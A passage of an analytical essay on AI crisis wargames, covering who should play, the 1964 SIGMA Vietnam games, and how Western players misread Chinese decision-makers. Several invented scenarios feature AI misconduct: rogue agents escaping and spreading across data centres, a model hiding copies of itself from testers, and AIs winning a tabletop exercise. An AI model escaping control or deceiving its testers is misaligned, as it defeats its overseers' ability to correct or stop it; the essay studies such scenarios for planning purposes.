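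Officials have to consider who is listening, too. Reporters had to leave the CSIS exercise before play began so that lawmakers and staff could be more candid, but the Associated Press watched the 2023 game, The Independent reported. Excluding reporters shows that organisers worry players will hold back in front of them, but nobody has measured how much more players say when reporters are absent.

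Serving officials also have reason to be cautious in a closed game. One who admits that the country couldn't defend its ports, or would abandon an ally, may be revealing a real weakness or plan to colleagues from other agencies. Repeating the published position is safer, so a group of officials may seem to agree when they are only reciting policy. Light role-play probably helps a little, because a player can present an awkward thought as something the secretary of state might argue. Former officials have less to lose, although they may still hope to return to government.

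In SIGMA, one official seemed to defend his own organisation. The April 1964 game suggested that bombing wouldn't make North Vietnam give up, and few people had more to lose from that result than General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force. According to Ford, who was there, LeMay joined the closing discussion and furiously charged that someone had rigged the game. *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) reports that critics complained the games gave too little weight to airpower. LeMay may have had a point, since the organisers' judgement determined what the bombs achieved.

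Many officials also lack the technical knowledge needed in an AI crisis. RAND's players looked for ways to attack the rogue AI, from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, even though the agents had already spread around the world. The analysts' group looked for a counterattack too, so this weakness isn't limited to officials. The expert who briefs the players can correct mistakes only if somebody asks the right question or the expert is free to interrupt.

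### Employees of AI labs

People who work at frontier labs are insiders too. They know who can switch off a model, how long it takes to retrieve the logs, and whether staff can be reached on weekends. But RAND recruited its outside analysts from universities and think tanks.

Labs and governments have taken part in the same game at least once. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports a joint exercise about a cyberattack involving a critical AI system. Participants said such an attack would require a different playbook from a typical hack.

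Lab employees have many of the same drawbacks as officials. An engineer may hesitate to contradict the chief executive, and a chief executive has as little time as a minister. Employees may be even more cautious than officials, because they may have signed confidentiality agreements and because regulators, competitors and potential litigants could be in the room. Their gap in knowledge is the opposite of the officials', since a lab employee may understand the escaped model very well but have no idea which agency can order a shutdown.

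In the invented cyberattack, the lab's players stalled because they feared lawsuits. The lab's real employees might not want to do the same in front of officials. They might be more frank if they played a fictional rival, though they would know less about its systems and contracts. It also helps to ask insiders about facts that someone can check. "How many hours would it take to give the government these logs?" is a better question for a lab employee than "Would your company hand them over?"

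### What the Vietnam games changed

Some organisers may accept these drawbacks because they hope that decision-makers who attend will later make better decisions. SIGMA is a good test of this because historians have the records of the games and know what the US government did next.

The two games of 1964 examined whether bombing North Vietnam would stop it from supporting the insurgency in the South. The Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* records that three teams of about 15 people played for four days in April. One team represented the United States and South Vietnam, another North Vietnam and the Viet Cong insurgents, and the third China. Ford describes the April players as working-level people, from lieutenant colonels to brigadier generals, though accounts of the series tend to stress its famous participants. Principals played the second game in September, among them Bundy,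 LeMay and General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

Both games ended badly for the American side. North Vietnam withstood the bombing and sent more troops south. By the end of the April game, the American side could either fight a much larger war, at the risk of bringing in China, or back down and lose prestige. In March 1965, the United States began sustained bombing of the North anyway and landed Marines in the South.

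A few people did use the results. George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, asked Secretary of State Dean Rusk why the government was considering air strikes when a recent game had shown that they wouldn't work. In October, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, Ball sent Rusk, Bundy and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara a long memorandum whose four options included a political settlement. But Ball had already studied the limited effects of bombing on Germany in the Second World War, so the game seems to have given him another argument more than it made him a sceptic.

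Schneider and Ganz are less convincing when they also count John McCone, the CIA director, among those who lost confidence in bombing because of the games. In March 1964 McCone already doubted that bombing could win the war without a stronger government in the South. Ford reports that by late 1964 McCone thought any American bombing should be sudden and large-scale. Two CIA officers who had played in April sent McCone a critical memorandum afterwards, but Ford never learned of any reaction.

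Wheeler is perhaps the most revealing case, because playing an adversary who resists bombing evidently didn't stop him from supporting it. Kempster (1985), in *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*, reports that Wheeler led the team playing North Vietnam and made clear that he wouldn't give in if he were in its commanders' place. Within about two months, after an attack on an American air base, the Joint Chiefs under Wheeler recommended air strikes on the North. He may have had other reasons to want the strikes, such as showing that attacks on Americans would bring retaliation.

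It is unclear whether the president knew the results. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results went beyond McNamara. According to Kempster, Robert Johnson, a State Department official who led a related study, believed the president probably did read them. In the Hoover Institution's *To War or Not to War* (2024), the historian H. R. McMaster describes a president who distrusted many advisers and made decisions with a few of them over lunch on Tuesdays.

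These accounts have different implications for anyone organising an AI crisis game. The organisers should have secured a better way to get the results to the president if they never reached him, but that wouldn't have helped if he read them and went ahead anyway. Robert Johnson's explanation was that policymakers felt they had no alternative, since they weren't prepared to accept a settlement that would probably lead to a Communist takeover. The games showed that their plan was likely to fail, but neither the games nor Johnson's committee produced another plan they could accept.

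The timing was also poor, because the president had ordered energetic planning for strikes on the North in March 1964, three weeks before the April game. Ford saw intelligence work "trot along behind" policy as the momentum for action grew. A government that has already spent billions on a national AI company might be equally hard to persuade with a game about the company's failure.

The war that officials fought in the game did resemble, in its broad course, the one their government went on to fight. In the September game, the player acting as president sent Marines to Vietnam on 26 February 1965, and real Marines landed on 8 March. The Hoover Institution reports that Jacquelyn Schneider warns against judging a game by its predictions. A single close date may be luck, and the players also knew the government's existing plans. Still, officials can apparently show organisers what a government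 is likely to do without changing their own minds about whether to do it.

### How to tell whether attendance matters

SIGMA is only one case, and it attracts historians because its warnings were so clear and had so little effect. Nobody knows what the president's advisers would have recommended without the games. Games have also prepared officers for decisions they hadn't yet made. Admiral Chester Nimitz said that nothing in the Pacific war surprised him except the kamikaze attacks, because officers at the Naval War College had played out a war with Japan so thoroughly beforehand. That preparation took years of repeated play, and one afternoon with a minister is unlikely to match it.

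The lawmakers' exercise of July 2026 is too recent to judge, but it shows why statements made after a game are weak evidence of the game's effect. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026) quotes McCaul as saying it was time to gain "a decisive American lead in the AI race". Before play, McCaul had told the participants that cyberattacks would lead any war, and mentioned earlier briefings on what AI could do in the wrong hands. The exercise may have strengthened these views but can hardly have created them.

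Two of McCaul's other remarks are more promising because they are specific. He wondered whether the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security were making full use of AI agents that simulate foreign powers, and he suggested exploring cyber weapons as part of military sales to other countries. Anyone can later check whether he raised these ideas in a hearing or a bill, but not whether he would have raised them without the game.

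Organisers who run many sessions could test this properly by inviting twenty agencies and drawing lots to decide which ten play in March and which ten in October. In September, they could count how many agencies in each group had named a contact at every major lab or agreed on a threshold for declaring an AI emergency. They should draw lots among agencies, not individuals, because officials who have played will talk to colleagues who haven't. With twenty agencies, the test could detect only a large effect, but it would still provide better evidence than a minister's praise.

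Having a government office co-host the game may also help. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes a full-day exercise in spring 2025 with players from government, universities and business. Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted it. A government host can bring the results to people who need them, though it may also be tempted to withhold results it dislikes.

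Before inviting a minister, organisers could find out which decisions the minister still has to make and when. If a decision is still open, they can build the game around it and include an alternative that the minister might accept. If the minister has already decided, it may be better to invite the deputies who will write the next set of options.

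## How do Western players misread Chinese decision-makers?

Officials' knowledge of their own government helps them much less when they play another one. General Wheeler's method in the SIGMA games was to ask what he would do in the North Vietnamese commanders' place. It gave the right answer about bombing, but the method is risky. Most Western players who decide for the Chinese president also use it, because they have little else to rely on.

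### Filling a gap with one's own reasons

This habit is an example of mirror-imaging. A standard warning against it is *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a collection of articles Heuer wrote for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986. The book describes mirror-imaging as a way of filling gaps in one's knowledge, and its examples include any thought that begins "if I were running the Indian Government".

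Suppose that in an AI crisis game, escaped AI agents have reached Chinese servers, and a Western player acting as China's leader has to decide whether to tell the public. The briefing sheet doesn't cover this, so the player relies on reasons that would matter in their own country: the story will leak anyway, the markets need reassurance, and the opposition will exploit any silence. The player decides that Beijing will make an announcement. The other players find this sensible because they would have weighed the same things, and nobody in the room knows enough about Chinese censorship to object. By the next turn, the American team is planning around the announcement.

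Much of the harm comes from nobody objecting to the misreading during the game. A colleague can challenge the same mistake in an analyst's written assessment even a week later. In a game, each turn builds on the last, so a wrong guess about Beijing in the first turn may have shaped everything by the third.

Heuer gives two examples from nuclear intelligence. In 1977, American agencies had evidence of what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many analysts, especially those who knew least about the country, dismissed it because South Africa had no enemy on which it could effectively use a nuclear weapon. In 1998, an Indian nuclear test surprised experts who had assumed that fear of American sanctions would deter the new government. Their reasoning may have been logical, but they misjudged what the government stood to gain and lose.

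Heuer accepts that mirror-imaging may be the only option when analysts can't find out how the other side thinks, but warns them never to put much confidence in the result. That advice is hard to follow because more information can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In an experiment Heuer describes, eight experienced horse-racing handicappers predicted 40 races with 5, 10, 20 and then 40 pieces of information about each horse. On average they were no more accurate with 40 pieces than with 5, but their confidence rose steadily. A thick briefing book on China could also make players more confident but no more accurate if it doesn't cover the decision they face.

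### What the experiments measured

In *Perceiving a Competitor*, a US Army War College monograph, Abbe (2026) argues that Americans and Chinese people misread each other in similar ways. Abbe uses "mirror imaging" for both the projection that Heuer describes and a related pattern that the psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner reported in 1961 after visiting the Soviet Union, where Russians' distorted picture of Americans was curiously like Americans' picture of them. Players can easily make both mistakes in one game. They might assume that Beijing has American reasons for its decisions at home and hostile motives for anything it does to Washington.

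The monograph reviews existing research and adds no new data. The most relevant experiments asked about military confrontations. In one, American adults said they would prefer to reduce military activity in the South China Sea, but generally expected Chinese citizens to prefer escalation. Participants who felt similar to Chinese people tended to assume that Chinese people shared their preference, while those who felt different were more likely to see Chinese people as competitive and keen to dominate.

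Kertzer and colleagues ran survey experiments in the United States and China in 2016. Both American and Chinese respondents saw their own side's actions as defensive and the other side's as offensive. The researchers then asked some respondents to consider the other side's perceptions before answering. Americans who did this became more willing to answer a conciliatory step with one of their own. Chinese respondents who did it leaned further towards escalation, because they took the conciliatory step as a sign of weakness. An American player who tries to imagine how Beijing sees a generous offer could therefore expect it to encourage conciliation when it might encourage escalation.

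Trying harder may not help Western players understand Chinese decision-makers much better. Landau-Wells (2024), in *Effort versus accuracy*, asked some Americans why they felt threatened by climate change or illegal immigration, and asked others to estimate those reasons. Only people who also considered the issue dangerous did better than chance. The rest were evidently trying, since their wrong answers were closer than random ones would have been, but they misunderstood the people they were thinking about. These were Americans judging other Americans, and nobody was trying to deceive them, so working out what frightens a foreign government is presumably harder.

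Abbe also draws on a large literature comparing "Western" and "East Asian" thinking, which is a weaker basis for playing a role. In one experiment, participants moved objects around a grid on the instructions of someone who couldn't see all of it. American students failed to take full account of the other person's view in 24 percent of trials, while Chinese students almost never made this error. But a similar experiment found much the same biases in British and Taiwanese adults. Judging which objects someone can see is also very different from judging what a minister fears.

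Several limits that Abbe acknowledges matter for games. Researchers may be more likely to publish differences than similarities, the Chinese participants were better educated than the population as a whole, and the research largely leaves out incentives and institutions. A player in the role of China's industry minister needs to know what the ministry would gain or lose from a shutdown, which can't be learned from an average difference between two groups of students.

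### Caricature and the single mind

Some players rely on a stereotype of Chinese leaders instead of projecting their own reasons onto them, which produces a caricature. In the South China Sea experiment, people who felt less similar to Chinese people relied more on stereotypes. This suggests that only telling players that Chinese leaders don't think as they do could push them from projection into stereotyping. In another study that Abbe cites, American and British students overestimated how far Chinese students held collectivist values. American adults were more accurate when they first thought about what they had in common with a Chinese student, so a little projection can evidently be better than a confident theory of Chinese culture.

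Western players may caricature China as always aggressive or as perfectly disciplined. Jeffrey Michaels and Michael John Williams, who designed a 2025 game about Taiwan at Syracuse University, complain that most wargames portray the Chinese military as a competent machine running at maximum efficiency. The history of that military's own computer wargames suggests it is less orderly. *The wargaming signalling paradox* (Ruzic, 2026) cites a 2015 analysis of the early systems, which found that leaders didn't trust them, offices weren't familiar with them and units didn't want to use them. Several organisations had built overlapping systems with little in common. Players should likewise doubt that an order from Beijing to shut down servers in eleven provinces would take effect within the hour.

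Players who make the single-mind assumption treat the leader, the ministries and the companies as one person with one set of aims. They overlook the possibility that people might protect their budgets or hide failed tests from superiors. This mistake is harder to notice because the imagined person may be moderate and wise. Abbe describes a related error in Iraq in 2003, when the occupation authority assumed that senior members of the Baath Party must be true believers. The purge that followed made a stable transition much more difficult. Abbe adds that Chinese soldiers may seek Communist Party membership mainly to advance their careers.

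Specialists sometimes disagree about which portrayal is distorted. At Syracuse, 25 experts, about half with expertise in China's military or the Communist Party, spent two days planning an invasion of Taiwan as Beijing might. They came to think that Chinese planners would hesitate to attack American forces first. The plan they found most plausible combined precision strikes on Taiwan's military with generous surrender terms. Vermilion's *Struggling Through the Problem Set*, a point-by-point reply on a blog about China, calls gradual military pressure a "very Washington-centric view". It cites China's campaigns in Korea, India and Vietnam as precedents for a massive opening attack.

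Vermilion in effect accuses the experts of mirror-imaging, while the experts think the usual American scenarios misread Beijing. Michaels and Williams concede that their players may have overcorrected for American misunderstandings. Neither side can check its view against a real Chinese war plan, so even a dozen specialists can produce a plausible move that nobody can refute.

### How players portrayed China in Intelligence Rising

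Many Western players have taken Chinese roles in Intelligence Rising, an AI game. Its facilitators, Gruetzemacher and colleagues, report that their players, who came mostly from the United States and Europe, were much more comfortable playing Western actors than the Chinese government or a Chinese company. Players portrayed the various actors more confidently over the years, but the facilitators say it isn't clear that the more confident portrayals were more accurate.

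The China these players portrayed was reassuring in some respects. It usually acted more predictably than the United States, and its government team put effort into safety research and raised safety with American companies. American companies went behind their government's back much more often than Chinese ones did. The players of the Chinese state and the Chinese company spent most of their turns planning together at one table, although the facilitators had introduced them as separate teams. In about a third of the most recent games, though, computing power was the main reason for China's actions against Taiwan, and its military seized the island's chip factories.

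The facilitators write that the games have made them more accepting of China "winning" an AI race, especially if an agreement protects the autonomy of Western states. One reason is that when China won, its players had often reduced the safety risks as much as possible. If Western players invented that caution, the games are not evidence that a Chinese victory would be relatively safe.

The portrayal may be accurate. A government without competitive elections can keep to a policy for longer, and Chinese companies have strong reasons to cooperate with the state. Gruetzemacher and colleagues lean towards this view, attributing the companies' conduct to a predisposition to support the government.

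Players may also have projected their own concerns, since many of them already worried about catastrophic AI risk. This could explain why China looked more responsible than the United States, even though the same kind of people played both. Western players have a detailed picture of Washington, with its campaigns and feuds, but probably a much vaguer one of Beijing, which leaves more room for their own priorities. Landau-Wells's result adds to this suspicion. Players who see runaway AI as the main danger might portray Chinese leaders accurately if those leaders share that fear, but not if they are more afraid of American dominance or unrest at home.

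The rules also helped to make China steady. Every two turns, or four years of game time, a dice roll could bring in a new American president, who often abandoned the previous strategy, while China had no elections. When an American government tried to nationalise an AI company, the facilitator could require an extra check to represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge. In an example with China, the government simply nationalises Baidu and gains a decisive advantage in cyber power. But the rules can't fully explain the unity of the Chinese teams. They moved to the same table without being told to, though having only one possible partner at home may have encouraged them.

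Adding more games with a careful, consistent China to the existing 43 wouldn't show which of these explanations is right, because such games would fit all of them. Heuer describes an experiment that illustrates the problem. The psychologist P. C. Wason showed people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to discover the rule behind them by proposing other sequences. Most people tried to confirm their first idea. Someone who suspected a rule about rising even numbers might propose 8, 10, 14, which fits that rule but also many others. The rule was any three rising numbers, and only six of the 29 participants had it right when they first thought they had found it.

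The organisers would need games in which the explanations predict different results. They could let a leadership struggle disrupt Chinese policy the way an election disrupts American policy. If China still looked steadier, the rules would be a less likely cause. They could also recruit players who are relaxed about AI risk. If those players gave China an equally cautious policy, projection would be a less likely cause. The existing games can't show which explanation is right because the facilitators filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43, and they describe China's caution as a typical pattern without counting how often it occurred.

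### How does this compare with Chinese AI policy?

Players have some grounds in Chinese sources for portraying Beijing as cautious about AI. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities. That September, Chinese cybersecurity bodies published a governance framework that listed loss of control among AI's dangers. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI published a more detailed framework for managing frontier risks, with "red lines" that models should not cross.

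Other policies favour fast adoption. In August 2025, China's cabinet, the State Council, set a target of more than 70 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027. Officials who have to meet that target and companies that have invested in meeting it would have reasons to resist a shutdown. A player who has read only the safety documents won't think of these objections.

Beijing has been less consistent than the China portrayed in Intelligence Rising. In April 2023, the internet regulator proposed strict rules for generative AI, but the version it issued with six other agencies in July was softer and exempted research that companies didn't offer to the public. The leadership's treatment of technology companies has changed even more. Regulators stopped the enormous share sale of Jack Ma's Ant Group in November 2020, but in February 2025 Ma was among the entrepreneurs at a meeting Xi held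 to encourage private business.

Chinese companies also want things that the state doesn't want them to have. In September 2025, according to press reports, the internet regulator told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market, although several had planned to order tens of thousands. The companies apparently complied, which supports the view that Beijing can usually get its way. But a company can obey an order that costs it money without sharing the state's aims, and players can't show this if the company and the government plan every move together from the first turn.

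Players have some evidence that China's government is cautious and that its companies are obedient, but not that Chinese decision-makers all think alike. This evidence doesn't show what would happen in an emergency, because published policies contain what the leadership is willing to say and its most important discussions are secret. Experts disagree even about China's long-term aims, and Abbe cites scholars who reject the common view in Washington that China seeks global dominance. Even a well-informed player would have to guess whether China's leader would believe an American warning.

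### A pause offer reaches Beijing

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes that if a US-led AI project stops training because of an imminent catastrophic risk, Washington should tell China about the pause, ideally with evidence that China can verify, and start working towards a non-proliferation treaty.

Suppose three Chinese teams receive an offer from Washington in an invented game. An American model has hidden copies of itself from its testers, and Washington has stopped all large training runs. Washington sends Beijing the test records and asks it to stop its own large runs within 72 hours.

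| | Mirror-imaged team | Caricatured team | Researched team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the Americans pause? | They are frightened, as anyone would be | They are weak | Its members disagree |
| What do Chinese companies do? | Stop once they understand the danger | Obey whatever Beijing orders | One asks to finish a run that has three weeks left |
| What is the reply? | Yes, with joint inspections | No, and China doubles its computing power | A technical meeting and a partial halt, with a request about chip controls |
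| What could change the reply? | Stronger or weaker evidence | Nothing | Relief from chip controls, more time, or a test that Chinese engineers can repeat |

The team that mirror-images, playing Chinese officials as if they thought like Americans, reaches a decision in twenty minutes. Its players find the evidence alarming, and they want inspections because they would want them in Washington. The team that plays a caricature of China decides even faster because it assumes from the start that China wants to win.

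The team that has read about Chinese AI policy gives its members different offices. The science official wants engineers to repeat the tests. The security official suspects the records are meant to trick Chinese labs into disclosing what their own models can do. The industry official asks why China should stop while American export controls still limit its access to chips, and passes on the company's request to finish its run. Nobody is sure the leader will see the file before the deadline. The team agrees to send engineers to a meeting and delay two of the largest runs, but makes no public promise.

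This reply isn't a forecast, and another researched team might refuse outright. In the experiment by Kertzer and colleagues, Chinese respondents tended to see conciliatory steps as weakness, which gives the caricatured team some support. But they were answering a 2016 survey about military moves, so their responses are weak evidence of how the leadership would treat a warning about AI. Even if the caricatured team were right by accident, its refusal would be of little use to the American players, because it would give them no objection to answer and no terms to improve.

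Organisers might report that pause offers work if they ran only the mirror-imaged version, or that such offers invite aggression if they ran only the caricatured one. The American offer would be the same in both versions, so the difference would come entirely from the people playing the Chinese team.

The American players can also misread a good Chinese team. Heuer cites a study of five surprise attacks in which analysts always trusted their general assumptions about the enemy over specific reports that contradicted them. Americans who are certain that Beijing would never stop may likewise misread the researched team's reply, dismissing the technical meeting as stalling and overlooking the two delayed runs.

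### Misreading other countries, and one's own

Chinese players misread Americans too. *The PLA Navy's Blue Team Center Games for War* (Martinson, 2024) describes a group of experts at China's Naval Command College who study potential enemies in order to play them, sometimes in enemy uniform. According to Ruzic, the group admitted in 2017 that it analysed adversaries from a Chinese perspective and gave them Chinese command systems and methods. Some of its games had turned into contests of "Red vs. Red". The group may have improved since then. Ruzic suspects that the wider problem persists, and points to a 2025 simulation by Beijing researchers in which a drone swarm had a 90 percent chance of defeating defenders limited to fixed responses. However, a technical drone simulation is weak evidence of how Chinese officers play Americans.

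American officers once treated Japan in much the same way. CIMSEC's *Being "Red"* recounts that students at the US Naval War College played both sides in the games of the 1920s and 1930s. The college had no dedicated team for Japan and assumed that the two navies would use similar tactics. Admiral Nimitz praised these games, so the assumption can't have been a disaster. Mirror-imaging probably does less harm when both sides have similar ships and face similar problems. But the kamikaze attacks surprised Nimitz, and few American officers would have ordered them.

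Players can struggle to portray even their own country's leaders. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that Americans had trouble switching quickly from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. Their portrayals of newly elected Republican presidents varied widely. The facilitators think this reflects real uncertainty about how such a president would act, but it could also mean that many of the players knew Democrats much better than Republicans.

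## What makes the portrayal of a foreign government more faithful?

People who run political games have long worried about whether players can portray foreign governments faithfully. Bloomfield (1959), in *Political Gaming*, doubted that "culture-bound Americans" would react as foreign leaders do, and wondered whether players should take up method acting. Organisers have mostly recruited specialists, kept a trained red team, invited people from the country itself or written better role sheets instead. There is little proof that any of these methods works, because hardly anyone has checked a portrayal against what the real government later did.

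### Specialists on the country

RAND's social scientists ran one of the first political games four times between February 1955 and April 1956. *Some Observations on Political Gaming* (Goldhamer and Speier, 1959) reports that all the players had spent time in the country whose government they represented and were familiar with many members of its ruling groups. In the last round, a career diplomat and two RAND researchers played the Soviet government (Emery, 2021, *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*).

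When the briefing doesn't cover a situation, specialists can draw on what they know about the government instead of their own reasons. RAND also required foreign teams to follow a "predicted strategy", meaning whatever they judged their government would do, while the American team could try anything it thought best. Without this rule, an expert might play a cleverer Soviet Union than the real one. An AI policy expert who has spent years thinking about what China ought to do could easily make the same mistake.

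Bloomfield points out that three developments in the 1956 game soon appeared in the newspapers: small Soviet withdrawals from Germany, a quarrel within NATO over using force against Nasser's Egypt, and rapid Soviet technological progress. But Bloomfield picked these successes afterwards and doesn't say how many predictions failed. Such successes also don't require specialists, since students at MIT anticipated the 1958 revolt of French settlers and soldiers in Algeria. Bloomfield had also heard that Japanese planners who played out an attack on the United States in the summer of 1941 correctly predicted some of Washington's later proposals.

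Specialists may be most useful for showing how a government falls short of its own plans. In RAND's last round, France's unstable government and unreliable promises exasperated the American team, much as they did in reality. A player who knew only France's official positions would probably have played France as a steadier ally.

However, specialists can share a mistaken picture of a country. One of RAND's organisers wrote that communists might be more patient than Americans and readier to sacrifice human values for a few chosen aims. Emery suspects this may have been projection. Specialists also disagree with each other. *A Wargame to Take Taiwan, from China's Perspective* (Michaels and Williams, 2025) reports that the Syracuse experts disagreed sharply over whether Beijing would blockade Taiwan and whether time was on its side. If organisers recruit only one specialist to play China, they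 may never hear the opposing view.

A cheaper option is to teach ordinary players about the country first. War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, describes a 50-hour course on China that spends 32 hours on two wargames in which half the students pursue Chinese objectives. The rest covers China's history, foreign policy and military. Such teaching probably prevents some basic errors, but the college doesn't report testing whether its students portrayed China more accurately afterwards.

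### A trained red team

Some players specialise in being the adversary. In *Seven Reflections of a Red Commander*, Sullivan (2024) draws on taking part in twelve American military wargames in five years, nine of them as head of the red team. Experts from military and civilian intelligence agencies support the Red commander, who has to turn their knowledge of the enemy's doctrine and weapons into a campaign. The red team also benefits greatly from practice, since it has fought many versions of the same war, while the American players are often trying out their war plans for the first time.

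An AI crisis game could have the same small group play the Chinese government in every run. The group would keep up with new Chinese regulations between runs and record its decisions and the reasons for them. The organisers would then not have to rely on whoever was willing to play China that day.

The evidence for red teams is mostly that they are hard to beat. Sullivan quotes General John Hyten, then the second-ranking officer in the US military, who said that a team that had studied the United States for 20 years "just ran rings around us" and knew what the Americans would do in advance. That makes the team a good opponent but not necessarily a faithful one, because real Chinese leaders sometimes misread Washington. If a red team understands every American signal, the game won't produce the misunderstandings that many crisis games are meant to find.

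Organisers can reduce this problem by giving the red team only what Beijing would know, as the separate briefing for the Chinese team did in the invented cyberattack scenario. It is harder to make players forget twenty years of studying Americans. Organisers could ask them to write down how Beijing would interpret each American message before replying to it, which might at least stop them from answering as Washington insiders.

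The other players may also reject what a good red team does. According to Sullivan, American players often dismiss a move by saying that it "would never happen" or that Red cheated. In Millennium Challenge 2002, a large exercise meant to validate a new way of fighting, retired Marine general Paul Van Riper led a red team that exposed flaws in the concept. The commanders reset the game and heavily constrained Red. In an AI crisis game, a facilitator who finds a Chinese refusal inconvenient could override the red team much less visibly by announcing that Beijing has reconsidered.

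### Players from the country itself

Bloomfield suggested letting foreign nationals play on their own "home team", perhaps alongside Americans. Americans and Chinese have done something like this together for more than 15 years. The Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis* draws on crisis simulations and dialogues between Americans and Chinese scholars, former officials and retired officers. A Beijing foundation connected with the Chinese military led the Chinese side, and two parts of the US Defense Department paid for the project.

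These simulations revealed problems that an all-American cast would have had trouble finding. Players were unsure which news outlets spoke for the other government. They also underestimated how long the other side needed to agree on an official position, so they read too much into its leaders' silence. The simulations and dialogues suggest that Chinese leaders tend to look for who is to blame and draw lessons from history, while American leaders treat a crisis as a problem to solve and pay little attention to the past. If Washington analysts play both governments, they are all likely to interpret two days without a reply the same way.

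Other joint exercises have covered narrower subjects. ITPro's *US and China stage cyber war simulations* reports that a Washington think tank and a Chinese institute organised cyber crisis simulations in both capitals. Fox News' *US and Chinese militaries hold disaster relief simulation as trust building exercise* describes officers from both countries discussing an earthquake in a fictional third country. Officers can represent their own armed forces fairly frankly in a scenario like that, because it doesn't set the two sides against each other.

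At least one joint role-play has also dealt with AI. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes unofficial (Track 2) talks between experts with close government ties. In one scenario, a weapon hit a plane and killed the other country's pilot, and the country responsible blamed an algorithm's mistake. The participants quickly recognised that neither government would believe this explanation without a lot of earlier work on safety standards and transparency. A former US official called the exercise an eye-opener for the Chinese participants, who had wanted to discuss broad principles, but this is only the American account of what they learned.

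The scenario was about a weapons accident, not an AI that escapes human control. Unofficial talks now cover loss of control, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, published by CISS, a centre at Tsinghua University. But people can discuss that danger for years without having to make an urgent decision, such as whether to shut down a data centre. Having Chinese participants play through even a simple version of the invented cyberattack would be very useful.

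Joint talks can also expose differences that a briefing would miss. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who took part, told DefenseScoop that the two sides talked past each other for some time because they defined lethal autonomous weapons differently. They understood the difference only after both had written down their definitions. Americans playing China would probably have used the American definition without noticing.

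The main weakness of this remedy is that Chinese players may not decide as China's leaders would. Scholars and retired officers may never have seen Xi Jinping make a decision, and the people who have are unlikely to take part. The former US official also assumed that someone at every meeting was there to collect information on the Americans. Chinese participants who expect their words to reach Beijing have good reason to repeat the official position. The organisers of the weapons role-play called the countries Green-Land and Blue-Land, which may have helped people speak freely but makes their decisions harder to treat as evidence about China.

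Émigrés can speak more openly, but some left long ago, and those who left because they opposed the government may portray it as more brutal or foolish than it is. Nationality alone doesn't help much. A Chinese engineering student in Boston may know less about how the State Council works than an American who has negotiated with it.

Organisers could make better use of Chinese participants by having some of them play the US government. Bloomfield once saw a strongly anti-American foreign student play the US secretary of state and come away with grudging admiration for the real one. In an AI crisis game, Chinese experts in American roles would show what they expect the United States to do. They can speak about that with some authority, and a real Chinese decision would depend heavily on such expectations.

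### Role briefs with factions and limits

A good brief can make an ordinary player less likely to treat a government as one person. RAND's rules allowed players to do only what the real executive was free to do. Players submitted moves in writing, and the referees could send back any that ignored legal or other constraints. A separate team called "Nature" introduced events that no government controlled, such as a famine or the death of an important person. An AI crisis game could use a similar team to give China's leaders trouble at home.

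The Quincy Institute manual has useful material for Chinese roles. Lower-level officials tend to delay bad news, intelligence reaches the top through separate channels, and the need for senior leaders to agree can slow a reply. Differences between the foreign ministry and the military affected how China handled several crises, including the American bombing of its Belgrade embassy in 1999.

Building these features into the rules is better than asking players to act Chinese, because the players then don't need to understand Chinese culture. Suppose the escaped agents reach a data centre in a Chinese province. The player in charge of the province learns about it on Monday and can report it or try to fix it quietly. The security and industry officials receive different accounts of the damage, and the player acting as leader sees only what the others pass on. If Washington calls on Tuesday, Beijing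 may honestly deny that there is a problem.

Official texts help players imitate what the government says and where it says it. The player brief for a US–China simulation by the Hoover Institution (2023) includes an invented article in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, which calls an American meeting with Taiwan's foreign minister a "blatant act of hostility". An organiser could tell the Chinese team which of its statements carry the leader's authority and leave the American team to work out which ones do.

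The weakness is that the brief may determine the result. If the sheet tells officials to hide bad news, a cover-up in the game doesn't show that real officials would do the same. The sheet could instead list what the provincial official would stand to lose from each choice, though the organisers would still have to estimate those losses. The manual's account of Chinese habits also comes mainly from political and military crises, and the ministries that oversee AI may behave differently.

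### Washington staffers as Chinese generals

A Hoover Institution game in autumn 2025 used specialist players and limited their authority. In the Vox article *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, Keating (2026) describes playing in it with political staffers from both parties and China policy specialists. They took the roles of vice chairs of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, and could only make recommendations to Xi.

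In the scenario, American and Chinese forces were facing off near Taiwan. A Chinese naval commander asked to switch on an AI system that could coordinate the defences of every ship in the area. It had reached 95 percent accuracy in tests but had never been used in combat. The players recommended using it only if a human approved each decision to fire. A few days later it malfunctioned and killed Americans anyway.

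Keating reports that all the groups in the game insisted on human approval and stuck to it however dangerous the crisis became. Chinese generals might well do the same, but human control over weapons is also a familiar idea in Washington, so the players may have given China their own caution. Real vice chairs would be advising a leader who has purged many senior officers, while these players had no careers at stake. The organisers could learn more by having similar people play the American side of the same decision. If both sides made the same choices for the same reasons, the Chinese roles probably had little effect on how people played.

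### Playing several Chinas

Organisers who can't tell which portrayal is right can use more than one. Players of the AI Futures Project's exercise have tried a version called "Optimal China", in which China's government was competent, alarmed about AI, and unwilling to accept either a global catastrophe or American dominance. Most of the other players played their roles as they expected the real actors to behave, and the AIs won easily. In an earlier game that made the US government competent and alarmed, the humans won easily because they agreed on a pause.

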